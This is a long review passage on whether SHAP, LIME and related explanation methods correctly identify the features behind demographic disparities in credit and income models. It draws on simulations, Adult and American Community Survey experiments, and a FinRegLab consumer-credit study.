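In SHAP's article, Lundberg tested his decomposition on a simulated lender. The simulation creates 10,000 applicants, about half of them women, and gives each one four hidden qualities: income stability, income amount, spending restraint and consistency. Each quality is a random number between 0 and 1. An applicant's creditworthiness is the product of the four, and the 40% with the lowest creditworthiness default.

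The model sees only imperfect records of these qualities: job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments. Sex affects neither the qualities nor the records unless Lundberg plants a fault. He trained boosted trees to predict default in seven scenarios and measured the gap as the difference in average log-odds of default:

| Scenario | Planted fault | Women's predicted risk | Features blamed |
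|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Same as men's | None |
| B | Women's incomes under-reported by up to $30,000 | Higher | Reported income |
| C | Women's late payments under-reported by up to two | Lower | Late payments |
| D | A quarter of women's defaults missing from the training labels | Same | None |
| E | As D, with a shopping score correlated with sex as an extra input | Lower | Shopping score |
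| F | As E, with women's job histories also under-reported | Same | Shopping score and job history, in opposite directions |
| G | As F, with sex as an extra input | Lower | Sex and job history, in opposite directions |

In scenarios B and C, the decomposition identified the altered feature and got the direction right, but the design nearly guaranteed this. Each of Lundberg's trees tests a single feature, so the log-odds are a sum of separate functions, one per feature, and a feature's attribution depends only on its own value. Three of the four features had the same distribution for women and men. Their contributions to the gap therefore had to be zero, apart from sampling error, and the whole gap had to come from the fourth. These two scenarios confirm little more than that the software does the arithmetic correctly.

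In scenario D, the labels record defaults for 30% of women and 40% of men, but the model predicts a default rate of about 35% for both groups because none of its four inputs is related to sex. The model therefore satisfies demographic parity, even though it overestimates the default rate for women and underestimates it for men.

In scenario E, Lundberg added a fictional "Brand X purchase score", which has a correlation of about 0.53 with sex and no bearing on creditworthiness. The model used the score to reproduce the missing defaults, and the decomposition attributed the gap to it. This describes the model correctly, since there was no gap without the score. However, an auditor who checked the shopping data for errors would find none, because the errors are in the labels. The decomposition attributes the gap to one feature in both scenarios B and E, but that feature is recorded incorrectly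 only in B.

In scenario F, the two faults offset each other, so the overall gap disappears, but the decomposition still shows both contributions. In Lundberg's example, a woman who has never shopped at Brand X still gets a worse credit score than she should, because the lender has under-recorded her job history and nothing offsets the error.

### Separating faulty labels from faulty features

In scenario G, Lundberg tried to distinguish faulty labels from faulty records by adding sex as an input. The shopping score's contribution moved to sex, while job history's contribution did not change. He concluded that the shopping score's contribution had come entirely from the labels and job history's entirely from the faulty records.

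The conclusion about the labels is probably too strong, because a model with sex as an input can also use it to correct for under-reported job histories. If such a model is linear and minimises squared errors, its average prediction for each sex equals that sex's average in the training labels. With default rates of 30% for women and 40% for men in those labels, the inputs' contributions to the difference must add up to −10 percentage points. If the faulty job histories add 4 points to women's predicted risk, sex must contribute −14 points, although the label bias is only 10. With correct labels, the contributions would add up to zero and sex would still contribute −4 points, so an auditor who followed Lundberg's reading would report a label bias that did not exist.

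The total of −10 points correctly measures label bias in this example, but the lender could get it without post-hoc explanations by comparing recorded default rates. An outside auditor could not run the test because it requires retraining the model.

Lundberg concedes a more basic limit, which is that the decomposition cannot distinguish an error in measuring income from a real difference in income. In scenario B, he knows that women earn as much as men because he wrote the program. If women earned less, reported income would still account for the gap. The two situations call for different remedies, because correcting a measurement error would make the model more accurate and narrow the gap, whereas a real difference leaves the lender to decide how to treat it. Lundberg's program includes a setting for a real difference in income, but none of the seven scenarios uses it.

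### Faults that leave the averages equal

Lundberg's faults in the features all shift women's average on some recorded feature, but a fault can also change the spread. A feature with the same average for both sexes but a wider spread among women contributes nothing to the gap in average score, yet it can help women at a high cut-off and men at a low one.

*Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) calls a feature's bias mixed when the feature favours one group in part of its range and the other group elsewhere. The paper introduces a measure that reports the two directions separately for each feature and tests it on synthetic models. In one model, the measure showed mixed bias from differences in spread in three features and bias in a single direction in two others. In other examples, the features' biases offset each other exactly, so the model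 as a whole had no bias.

### The inspector on artificial data

Mougan and colleagues tested their inspector on simpler data. They drew 10,000 cases with three independent, normally distributed features, $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$. The protected attribute depends only on whether a fourth variable, $X_4$, is positive, and the model is not given $X_4$. The researchers varied the correlation between $X_3$ and $X_4$, written $\gamma$, from 0 to 1.

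In the "indirect" case, the outcome is a logistic function of $X_1 + X_2 + X_3$, so the model uses a proxy for the protected attribute. In the "uninformative" case, the outcome depends only on $X_1 + X_2$, so the proxy is available but doesn't help predict the outcome. The researchers trained boosted trees on a third of the data and logistic-regression inspectors on another third, then tested the inspectors on the rest. They compared inspectors trained on the attributions, the model's predictions, the raw inputs, or the inputs and predictions together.

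For a model that has learned the outcome exactly, the best possible AUC can be calculated. In the indirect case, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{2}} \quad\text{from the attributions and}\quad \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{6}} \quad\text{from the predictions.}$$

These formulas, with the matching ones for the other cases, give:

| Inspector trained on | Proxy used, $\gamma = 0.5$ | Proxy used, $\gamma = 1$ | Proxy ignored, $\gamma = 0.5$ | Proxy ignored, $\gamma = 1$ |
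|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Predictions | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Raw inputs | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

Mougan and colleagues' results follow this pattern. The inspector trained on attributions responded to the proxy only when the model used it. Both inspectors that received the raw inputs raised false alarms when the model ignored the proxy.

The groups' outcomes overlap more than their attributions because the predictions mix the proxy with two features unrelated to the protected attribute. The lower AUC from predictions reflects this overlap, so it is not a weakness in an audit of demographic parity, although the researchers count it as one. The inspector trained on predictions was also correct in both cases, and with about 3,300 test cases it would usually detect a correlation as low as 0.1. The attributions add the chance to identify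 the feature responsible.

To test that, Mougan and colleagues ran a further simulation with four inputs. Two were unrelated to the protected attribute, one had a correlation of $\gamma$ with the variable behind it, and one had half that correlation. When the model used all four, the inspector gave almost no weight to the unrelated features. Its weights on the two proxies grew with $\gamma$, and the stronger proxy's weight grew faster. When the model used neither proxy, all the weights were close to zero. The inspector therefore met Mougan Navarro's definition of an "accountable" method, which is one that identifies the features that produce the planted discrimination.

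The method passed a test in which all the features had equal coefficients, so the test could not reveal the scale problem in the inspector's weights. The outcomes also contained no random noise, which made it easy for the model to learn to ignore a useless proxy.

### Simulations by other researchers

The two independent simulations below both plant biases and apply explanation methods, but neither checks whether an explanation identifies the planted source. In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) tested whether LIME describes a model equally well for two groups. They measured LIME's fidelity, or how often its simple local model makes the same prediction as the model it explains. Their data had 20,000 cases, a sensitive attribute and two other variables.

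Most of the planted faults produced only small fidelity gaps between the groups. Under-representing one group in the training data, or leaving out a relevant variable, produced gaps of at most 1.6 percentage points. Removing part of one group's range from the training data produced gaps of up to 4.5 points. The gap was much larger, reaching 27.6 points for one neural network, when the same variable raised the chance of a favourable outcome in one group and lowered it in the other. For logistic regression it stayed below 0.6 points, because LIME can easily describe a linear model even when the model fits one of the groups badly.

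An auditor who compares LIME's coefficients between men and women could therefore be comparing an accurate description with a poor one. The reversal that causes this resembles Dwork's example of finance and mathematics students, and an auditor would particularly want to find it. Shapley values cannot fail in this way because they always add up to the model's output, but they can still divide that output misleadingly.

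Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*, simulated a more realistic lender. Members of the privileged group are wealthier and more likely to have a job, a car and a house. They also join a network of trusted peers more easily and benefit further from its transactions. The lender can also raise the privileged group's qualification scores by 40%, 50% or 60% and cut the other group's by the same percentage. These three adjustments and a setting with no adjustment, each combined with four levels of group representation, give 16 scenarios. The researchers withheld wealth, credit score, education and trust from the classifiers, so any bias had to come through proxies.

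This would be a demanding test of whether attributions trace a gap to its source. Inácio and colleagues instead used Shapley values to show how a classifier changes when its training enforces demographic parity. For one randomly chosen applicant in each setting, they plotted the features' contributions and interactions with and without this constraint. The constraint generally spread the contributions over more features. In the most biased setting, however, the strongest interaction remained even though the constraint brought the groups' approval rates close together. A large attribution for one applicant does not necessarily mean a large contribution to the gap between groups.

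### When the auditor does not know what to look for

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied people who, unlike Lundberg and Mougan and colleagues, did not know what bias had been planted. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of a single class so that the model learned to rely on it. They also trained normal models, which ignored these signals.

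For images, attributions are heatmaps. On hand X-rays with the tag, heatmaps from models that relied on the tag had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to a map that marked only the tag, where 1 means identical. Heatmaps from the normal models scored 0.46 to 0.61, so an auditor might well conclude that a model relied on the tag when it did not use it at all. The heatmaps were much less useful for detecting the blur, even when the researchers knew it was there.

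Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model. Some participants knew that the model might rely on irrelevant signals and the others did not. These are the median ratings for the models that did rely on one:

| Explanation | Participants without a warning | Participants with a warning |
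|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more doubtful, but they did not reject the faulty models without a warning. Even when people were warned, only the group given concept scores rejected them. Concept scores test a model's reliance on concepts that the user specifies, so somebody must already suspect the right concept.

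In reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human reader with a classifier, much as the inspector does. The researchers trained 100 image models with a planted signal and 100 without, then trained the classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of model had produced it. On 60 models it had not seen, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with heatmaps from one dataset and at least 98% of the time with heatmaps from another. In the second dataset, it did almost as well on images from unrelated classes that contained no planted signal, even though the researchers could see nothing unusual in those heatmaps.

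So the explanations contained information that people missed. But the classifier was trained on 140 models already labelled as faulty or normal, and the faulty ones all had the same kind of signal. An auditor examining a single model has no such training data. The inspector is more practical because the only labels it needs are the applicants' sex. It can detect that attributions differ between men and women, but not whether the difference comes from faulty records, biased labels or real circumstances.

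### Few features and weak correlations

The tabular simulations that test whether explanations identify the right features have few inputs. Lundberg's models have four to six and Mougan and colleagues' have three or four, so there are few wrong features to pick. The inputs are also easy to tell apart. In Lundberg's program, the most closely related pair, reported income and credit inquiries, has a correlation of only about 0.55, and in the inspector's main experiment the inputs are independent.

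The hardest cases for attribution involve near-copies, such as declared income and the income on a tax return, and these simulations contain none.

Lundberg also ran each scenario with a single random seed, so his results show that the decomposition can find a planted fault, but not how often it does. Like Mougan and colleagues, he was testing his own method. A more convincing trial would have one team set the penalties in a simulator like Inácio and colleagues' and another team, with only black-box access and a sample of applicants, identify which features produced the gap. Repeating this over many settings, including some with no planted bias, would give an error rate for the features identified.

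## Experiments on census and other real data

The true source of a parity gap in real data is unknown, so researchers cannot verify an explanation directly. They can check whether different methods attribute the gap to the same features, and whether one method still does so after a change of model or settings. Agreement is weak evidence that an explanation is correct, since two methods can share a mistake. Researchers often learn more when results differ, because the difference may come from a choice that the audit report should state.

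Much of the evidence comes from Adult, a set of 48,842 US census records published in 1996. The task is to predict whether each person earns more than $50,000 a year, and far more men than women in the data earn that much.

### A network that stopped using sex

Begley and colleagues trained a small neural network with 12 inputs on the Adult dataset, including sex, marital status and "relationship", which records household roles such as husband or wife. Marital status contributed more than any other feature to the network's accuracy, and it also accounted for a large part of the 19.3 percentage point parity gap.

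They then trained the network for another 200 batches with an added penalty. For each person, the penalty grew with the difference between the network's output when sex was set to male and when it was set to female, with all other inputs unchanged. They adapted the idea from Dimanov and colleagues, who had shown that a developer can suppress the apparent importance of a protected attribute without changing a model's predictions much.

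After this retraining, changing a person's recorded sex no longer affected the output. More than 98% of the network's predictions on the test data stayed the same, and so did its accuracy. The gap fell only to 0.184. The contribution of sex dropped to zero, while those of marital status and relationship rose.

Both explanations are correct for their networks, since the first network used sex and the second did not. However, the contribution of sex does not measure how much the gap would shrink without it. Suppose sex had contributed 0.05 to the original gap. Because the contributions must add up to the total gap, those of the other 11 features would together have risen by 0.041, and only 0.009 of the original gap would have disappeared.

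An auditor who looked only at the attribution of sex would therefore have passed the second network and questioned the first, although the two classify nearly everyone the same way. The sum of the contributions would not mislead the auditor in this way, but it only gives the size of the gap. A more informative report would treat sex, marital status and relationship as one block. If the other nine features kept their contributions, the block's share of the gap fell by only 0.009.

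The experiment covers one network, deliberately retrained once, so it cannot measure how often attributions shift in this way. It does show that the shift can happen on real data while the network's decisions hardly change.

### Marital status with the opposite sign

Amri-Jouidel and colleagues applied their two-stage method to the same dataset and got a different result for marital status. Their classifier used age, years of education, weekly working hours and marital status as inputs, and averaged the predicted probabilities of five models, including a random forest and a logistic regression. They concluded that age and working hours penalise women, while marital status penalises men.

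They explained the gap in equal opportunity, not demographic parity. Equal opportunity here compares how often the classifier correctly identifies men and women who earn more than $50,000. Their figures imply that it found about 84% of the high-earning men and 60% of the high-earning women.

The method reports one column of contributions for men and another for women, but each column mixes the two groups' rates. The test data contained 2,862 high-earning men and 501 high-earning women, and with those numbers the Shapley results convert into direct contributions to each group's rate, in percentage points:

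| Feature | Men's rate | Women's rate | Gap (men minus women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 24.1 | 2.6 | +21.5 |
| Working hours | 13.8 | −0.2 | +14.0 |
| Education | 15.2 | 11.9 | +3.3 |
| Marital status | 31.1 | 45.9 | −14.8 |
| Total | 84.2 | 60.2 | +24.0 |

Marital status helps the classifier find high earners of both sexes, but it helps more with women, so it narrows the gap by about 15 points without penalising men in any ordinary sense. Age and working hours hardly help to find high-earning women. Education's contribution to the gap is too small to distinguish from zero.

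#### Do the two studies conflict?

Marital status widens the gap between men and women in Begley and colleagues' network but narrows it in Amri-Jouidel and colleagues' classifier. Its contribution has the same sign as the total gap in the first study and the opposite sign in the second. A difference in sign convention cannot explain this, because subtracting the men's value from the women's, instead of the reverse, flips the sign of the total and of every contribution.

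The choice of gap could be the reason. For example, a classifier might predict high earnings only for married people. If 60% of men and 20% of women are married, it has a parity gap of 40 points in favour of men. If 80% of high-earning men and 90% of high-earning women are married, it also has an equal-opportunity gap of 10 points in favour of women. Marital status is the classifier's only feature, so it accounts for all of both gaps.

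Comparing the marriage rates of high-earning men and high-earning women can test this explanation. If the men are married more often, the choice of gap does not by itself account for the reversal.

The value function would then be a more likely cause. Begley and colleagues use one network throughout, whereas Amri-Jouidel and colleagues describe training a classifier on each subset of features. A classifier trained without marital status might miss most high-earning women because they work shorter hours, and adding marital status would let it identify the married ones. Marital status would then appear to help women, even if the finished classifier favours married people and more men than women are married.

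The models also differ. Begley and colleagues' network includes sex and relationship, so attribution can be split between them and marital status, whereas the four-feature classifier includes neither.

The two papers neither contradict nor confirm each other, because they explain different gaps in different models with different rules for absent features. To find out which difference matters most, a researcher could decompose both gaps in one classifier with both value functions. Begley and colleagues' result is the relevant one for an audit of demographic parity.

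Pelegrina and colleagues had identified marital status as the main source of gender disparity, but Amri-Jouidel and colleagues found that it works in the opposite direction. They report a negative contribution for marital status and state that a negative contribution offsets the disparity. Their conclusions nevertheless list marital status among the known sources of disparity that their method recovers.

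#### Five rules and one classifier

Amri-Jouidel and colleagues applied five division rules to the same classifier, which tests how much the answer depends on the rule. Under all five, age and working hours widen the gap and marital status narrows it, although the effect of marital status is not significant under one of them, the Solidarity value. The effect of education changes sign from rule to rule.

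The rules agree much less on the sizes of the contributions. Age accounts for 54% of the gap under the Solidarity value, 89% under the Shapley value and 170% under the Equal Surplus value. The researchers' majority vote doesn't show this spread because it counts only whether each rule finds a significant difference. An auditor could reasonably report that age works against women in this classifier, but not what fraction of the gap it causes.

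Under the Equal Surplus value, the difference between two features' contributions equals the difference between their effects when each is used alone. The published values therefore imply that a classifier using only age would favour men by 61 points more than one using only marital status. This difference is surprisingly large, so anyone repeating the study should check those two classifiers first.

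#### Two corrected models

Both teams also explained a model after correcting it for fairness. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues adjusted their classifier's decisions with a standard algorithm for equalising error rates. The gap between men and women in the share of high earners correctly identified shrank from 24 points to about 2, and the remaining gap is not statistically significant. Most of the change came from men, whose rate fell from 84% to about 69%, while women's rose from 60% to about 66%. Every feature's contribution to the gap fell close to zero.

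Begley and colleagues trained a correction to their network that reduced the parity gap. In the corrected network, marital status and several other features still pushed men's and women's predictions apart, but sex and relationship now pushed them back together by almost the same amount, so the network came close to parity by using sex to compensate for its proxies.

An auditor who measured only the outputs would see two successful corrections. The contributions show that each feature has little effect on the gap in one model, while in the other the features have large effects that cancel. But the contributions may exaggerate this difference. If Amri-Jouidel and colleagues corrected the classifier separately for each subset of features, every contribution had to be near zero, regardless of how the full classifier behaved.

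### Racial groups in the American Community Survey

Mougan and colleagues also tested their inspector on newer data, the 2014 Californian records from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. In four separate tasks, models predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000, has a job, commutes for more than 20 minutes, or lives at the same address as a year earlier. The protected attribute was race, in five categories, and the researchers reported results for nine of the ten possible pairs of categories.

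For each pair, the researchers trained boosted trees and logistic-regression inspectors as in their simulations, and repeated this 30 times with different random splits. One inspector was trained on the model's attributions, and a second only on its predictions. When the researchers assigned people to groups at random, the inspector trained on attributions had an AUC of 0.501, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

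These are some of the averages from a further comparison over 100 random samples. The last column is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap in selection rates at any cut-off:

| Task | Groups | AUC from attributions | AUC from predictions | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Asian, Other | 0.79 | 0.71 | 33.8 |
| Income | Other, Black | 0.72 | 0.63 | 21.6 |
| Income | Black, Mixed | 0.60 | 0.52 | 5.5 |
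| Employment | Other, Black | 0.74 | 0.52 | 3.6 |
| Same address | Asian, Black | 0.67 | 0.50 | 3.2 |

The paper labels the last column as p-values, but the figures rise as the groups' scores move apart, which p-values would not do.

The inspector that used attributions had the higher AUC in all 36 comparisons. The attributions add up to the output and therefore contain all the information in it, so this result was almost inevitable and only the size of the difference is informative.

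In the rows for the Other and Black groups, the AUC is almost the same for income and employment, but the largest gap in selection rates is six times as wide for income. An auditor could not tell from the AUCs alone which model is further from parity.

Mougan and colleagues emphasise cases where the attributions differ between groups but the predictions do not, which they describe as discrimination that a parity test misses. Some of these cases are weaker than they seem, because the researchers count any prediction-only AUC below 0.55 as no violation of parity. For White and Mixed people in the income task, that AUC was 0.546 with a standard deviation of 0.005, which indicates a small but clearly detectable difference between the groups' predictions.

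In the address task, the predictions for Asian and Black people were practically indistinguishable (AUC 0.503), but the attributions separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.67. An auditor should still check each feature's average attribution by group before calling this discrimination, because slight use of a single feature could also produce that separation.

#### Which features the inspector blamed

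In the income task, the inspector's weights pointed to education as a source of the difference between racial groups, and weekly hours mattered much less. In the employment and commuting tasks, education was again prominent, along with the area where people lived. In the address task, ancestry was the most important feature.

These results don't conflict with the Adult results, where age and hours separated men from women, because the two experiments compare different groups. But the finding about ancestry is a reason for caution, because ancestry predicts race very well, so an inspector will rely on it if the model uses it at all, however little it affects the predictions.

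The inspector no longer attributed the disparity to education when the researchers repeated the income analysis for White and Other people in an appendix, using linear models in place of boosted trees. Its weight on education was −0.007, compared with 0.58 for class of worker (a person's type of employer) and 0.35 for marital status. A weight near zero does not rule out education as a source of the disparity, however, because the inspector needs less weight on a feature that the model relies on heavily.

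The AUC varied less between models than the features blamed for unfairness did. With a logistic-regression inspector, it ranged only from 0.77 to 0.82 across five kinds of audited model. It was lower for decision trees limited to one or two levels, and it rose with depth before levelling off. Mougan and colleagues conclude that simpler models are less unfair. A plainer explanation is that a one-level tree tests a single feature, so its attributions contain little information about anything, including race. The tree could still have a wide parity gap if that feature were education.

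### Comparisons that cannot settle the choice of method

In the same appendix, Mougan and colleagues compare the interventional and observational variants of the Shapley value on all four tasks. The inspector's AUC was identical to at least five decimal places, and they call the differences negligible. But a different result was very unlikely because both the audited model and the inspector were linear, so the test is weak evidence that auditors can use either variant.

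Consider a model that adds two standardised features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with a correlation of 0.8. For normally distributed data the two variants give these attributions:

| | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
| Observational | $1.4x_1 - 0.4x_2$ | $1.4x_2 - 0.4x_1$ |

The two kinds of attribution differ considerably, but a linear inspector can undo the mixing. If only $x_1$ helps to identify the group, the inspector puts weights of 1 and 0 on the interventional attributions. On the observational attributions, weights of 0.78 and 0.22 recover $x_1$ exactly. The inspector therefore makes the same guesses in both cases, so its AUC is the same. This holds for any linear model with nonzero coefficients, provided that no feature is an exact combination of the others.

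The AUCs therefore match because of the algebra, and would match however much the variants' attributions differed. The weights are a better test because they change in the example. In the income task they barely changed, apart from a minus sign on working hours that looks like a misprint. Such small changes are odd for features as closely related as marital status and relationship, and suggest that the two software settings computed nearly the same attributions.

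With boosted trees, the variants can differ in ways that no linear inspector can undo, so an auditor still has to choose a variant and report which one was used.

LIME gave similar but less stable results, and these are even weaker evidence about real data because Mougan and colleagues obtained them only on simulated datasets. Mougan Navarro's thesis also lists the LIME comparison under experiments on synthetic data. When Mougan and colleagues timed LIME and SHAP on random numbers, LIME was much slower, and the gap grew with the number of people and features. No one in this line of work has yet shown that LIME would attribute a gap in census predictions to the same features as Shapley values do.

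### Less reliable explanations for some groups

Comparing explanations between groups assumes that they are about equally accurate for each group. Popoola and Sheppard write that explanation quality is systematically lower for demographic minorities, and they credit Begley and colleagues with documenting this. Begley and colleagues' experiments on Adult divide accuracy and the parity gap among features and compare ways of correcting a model. They do not support the claim, because they do not measure explanation quality separately for men and women.

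The simulations by Mhasawade and colleagues remain a better reason for concern, since LIME's explanations of some models were much less faithful for one group than for the other. Any estimate is also less precise for a smaller group.

The Adult test data include 501 high-earning women and 2,862 high-earning men, so the share of high earners that the classifier finds is measured less precisely for women. The 95% interval for that share runs from about 56% to 64% for women and from 83% to 86% for men. The two-stage method obscures this difference in precision because each of its columns combines both groups' rates. For marital status, the interval is 0.15 wide in the men's column and 0.17 in the women's, which makes the two look almost equally well measured.

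The inspector's results also vary more for some pairs of groups than for others. In the employment task, the standard deviation of its AUC was 0.028 for the pair of Black and Mixed people and 0.007 for the pair of White and Other people. An auditor can reduce this kind of error by collecting more records from the smaller groups, but that would not fix a poor fit like LIME's.

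## What happens when the blamed features are removed or changed

If a feature produces a disparity, removing or changing that feature should reduce the disparity. Researchers can check this on real data without knowing the disparity's true source. This test is stronger than comparing explanation methods, which can share a mistake, because the size of the disparity after the change doesn't depend on any explanation.

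The result does depend on how the auditor acts on the feature. Suppose a lender's linear model uses income and savings, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 between them. The coefficients are 0.10 for income and 0.05 for savings, and women average half a unit less than men on both. Income contributes −0.05 to the gap in average score and savings −0.025, so an auditor correctly attributes two-thirds of the gap to income. With equal numbers of men and women and normally distributed data, acting on income has these effects:

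| Action | Remaining gap | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.075 | |
| Add half a unit to every woman's income and change nothing else | −0.025 | 67% |
| Reweight the applicants until men and women have the same incomes | −0.005 | 93% |
| Remove income and retrain the model | −0.065 | 13% |

Reweighting removes more than income's own contribution because men and women with the same income also have similar savings. Retraining removes much less because the coefficient on savings rises from 0.05 to 0.13 in the new model. The new model also explains 18% less of the variation in repayment, and most of the gap remains. Begley and colleagues' network behaved similarly when it stopped using sex. With collinear features, the gap might hardly change. A gap that remains after retraining is therefore weak evidence that the auditor blamed the wrong feature.

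### A trial on consumer credit

FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation in Washington, ran all three kinds of test with researchers at Stanford's business school. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) reports the results and updates a version from April 2022. The funders included JPMorgan Chase, a large lender.

The data came from one of the three main US credit bureaus and covered just over 600,000 people who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. The models predicted whether an applicant would fall seriously behind on a card, go bankrupt or have a card debt written off within two years. They could use up to 652 features, such as late payments, balances and credit limits, but not credit scores, location or estimated income. The researchers inferred race from names and addresses, and compared Black and Hispanic applicants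 with non-Hispanic white ones.

Blattner and colleagues built four models. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 of the 652 features, while a set of boosted trees and a larger neural network used all of them. Four companies added models of their own. The main measure of disparity was the adverse impact ratio, which is the ratio of approval rates used in the four-fifths rule. With cut-offs set so that the predicted default rate among approved applicants was 5%, the ratio ranged from 0.66 for the logistic regression to 0.81 for the larger network. Blattner and colleagues warn that lenders' own models probably have smaller disparities, because lenders test and revise them before use.

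Seven companies that sell tools for examining models took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. Six of them named the ten features most responsible for the disparity in each model, and some used two methods. With three open-source methods that the researchers added, there were 11 in all:

| Basis of the method | Number | How it chose features |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 6 | Combined attributions with information about race. Two of the six compared the groups' average attributions, as Lundberg does |
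| LIME or permutation importance | 2 | Looked for features both correlated with race and important to the model |
| No measure of importance | 3 | Altered one feature at a time and recomputed the disparity, or looked for the features that best predict race |

Permutation importance is the loss of accuracy when the values of a feature are in random order.

### Whether the named features mattered

In the reweighting test, the researchers sampled extra white applicants until both groups had about the same distribution of a named feature. They then recalculated the disparity and compared the result with reweighting on randomly chosen features. These are the average increases in the adverse impact ratio after they equalised three features at once:

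| Model | Top three named features | Three random features |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Small neural network | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Boosted trees | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Larger neural network | 0.23 | 0.12 |

Changing randomly chosen features also reduced the disparity considerably, probably because so many items in a credit file are related. The comparison with random choice is therefore more informative than the size of the improvement. When the researchers equalised one feature at a time, the SHAP methods beat random choice 98% of the time, and LIME and permutation importance beat it 88% of the time. The methods that ignored importance beat it only 19% of the time; a feature can be closely related to race and still have little influence on the model.

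The researchers also changed all ten named features at once, in the direction that should help minority applicants, and left the other features alone. For the boosted trees, this reduced the gap in average predicted risk from 0.57 to 0.51 standard deviations. Changing random features left the gap at 0.57, and changing close correlates of the named features reduced it to 0.56. For the larger network, changing the named features reduced the gap from 0.56 to 0.48, while changing either random features or close correlates resulted in a gap of 0.57.

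At a cut-off of 10% predicted risk, however, the disparity in approvals grew, with the adverse impact ratio falling from 0.63 to 0.51 for the boosted trees and from 0.67 to 0.60 for the larger network. Random changes had similar effects. The study's main claim that changing the named features "sizably reduces disparities" therefore doesn't hold for approvals by the complex models at this cut-off. Blattner and colleagues point out that in such models the same change can lower one applicant's predicted risk and raise another's.

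The methods that did best in these tests also tended to agree with one another. On the complex models, the most accurate methods shared nearly six of their ten features, and nearly seven after the researchers grouped features with similar descriptions. The least accurate methods shared fewer than one.

### Looking for a less discriminatory alternative

A less discriminatory alternative is a model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. In US discrimination claims based on unequal results, even if a lender shows a business justification for its policy, the claimant can win by showing that another policy would meet the same goal with less discrimination (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024). The CFPB has since removed the effects test from its credit rule, but a lender may still want such a model.

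Lenders have traditionally looked for a less discriminatory model by finding the features that contribute most to the disparity, then dropping or transforming them. In one trial, two companies recommended dropping features. A third recommended giving different weights to applicants in the training data, which had almost no effect.

The other three methods automated the search. The research team's method added the disparity to the quantity that training minimises, and one setting controlled the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. One company combined this approach with adversarial debiasing, which penalises a model if a second model can guess applicants' race from its predictions. Another company tried many combinations of features and training settings without using race, leaving the lender to compare the resulting models.

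For the boosted trees, the better of the feature-dropping recommendations reduced the disparity but cost a lot of accuracy. The worse one cost accuracy and didn't reduce the disparity. The researchers plotted these results on charts without giving the figures. The automated methods typically raised the adverse impact ratio by about 0.10 and lowered the model's AUC for predicting default by about 0.025, from a starting value of about 0.87. At a cut-off of 20% predicted risk, the fairest model from each automated method had these approval rates:

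| Model | Minority applicants | White applicants | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 56% | 78% | 22 |
| One automated method | 66% | 80% | 14 |
| Another | 67% | 78% | 11 |
| The third | 76% | 86% | 10 |

The extra approvals included people who went on to default. The rate of mistaken approvals among minority applicants rose by 7, 8 and 16 percentage points respectively. The rate of mistaken refusals fell, but the published figures can't all be right, because one method supposedly cut it by 23 points from a starting rate of 20%.

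Dropping features sometimes helped the logistic regression. Blattner and colleagues call this partly an artefact, because they had let a selection procedure replace the dropped features with others. Dropping features also improved the adverse impact ratio of one company's own model with little loss of accuracy, but they found no improvement when they measured the gap in average predictions instead.

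The automated methods' gains held up on a second set of applicants, 28% of whom were minorities, compared with about 20% in the first. When the companies weren't given these applicants' race, achieving the same improvement lowered AUC by only 1 to 2 more points. This matters because lenders don't know whether they may use race in training. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting*, a summary from December 2023, lists the legality of such debiasing techniques among the questions for regulators.

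### Wrong features or wrong remedy

Dropping the named features might have failed because the tools named the wrong ones, or because removal was the wrong remedy. For the eight methods that measured importance, the evidence mostly suggests that removal was the wrong remedy. Their features did better than random ones in the reweighting test, and usually in the test on average predicted risk. The models also had plenty of substitutes for the dropped features. For example, a credit file can record mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late as separate features, so a model that loses one can use the other two. For the three methods that did not measure importance, it is more plausible that they named the wrong features, since they usually did worse than random choice.

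The study can't settle the matter, because it doesn't identify which company produced which result and its labels change from one section to the next. A reader can't tell whether the companies that recommended dropping features were among those that had named them accurately. Dropping random features for comparison, or whole families of related features, would also have helped. The automated methods can change the influence of hundreds of features at once, so they don't test any particular feature, and their success isn't evidence against the named ones.

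Blattner and colleagues say they cannot confirm that the named features are the most important causes of the disparities. They also say that dropping features failed when lenders used the lists "mechanically", which leaves open whether an experienced analyst, who could see all the feature names, would do better. None of the seven companies appears to have published a reply. At least one of them, SolasAI, sells software for finding fairer models, so the result may have suited that company.

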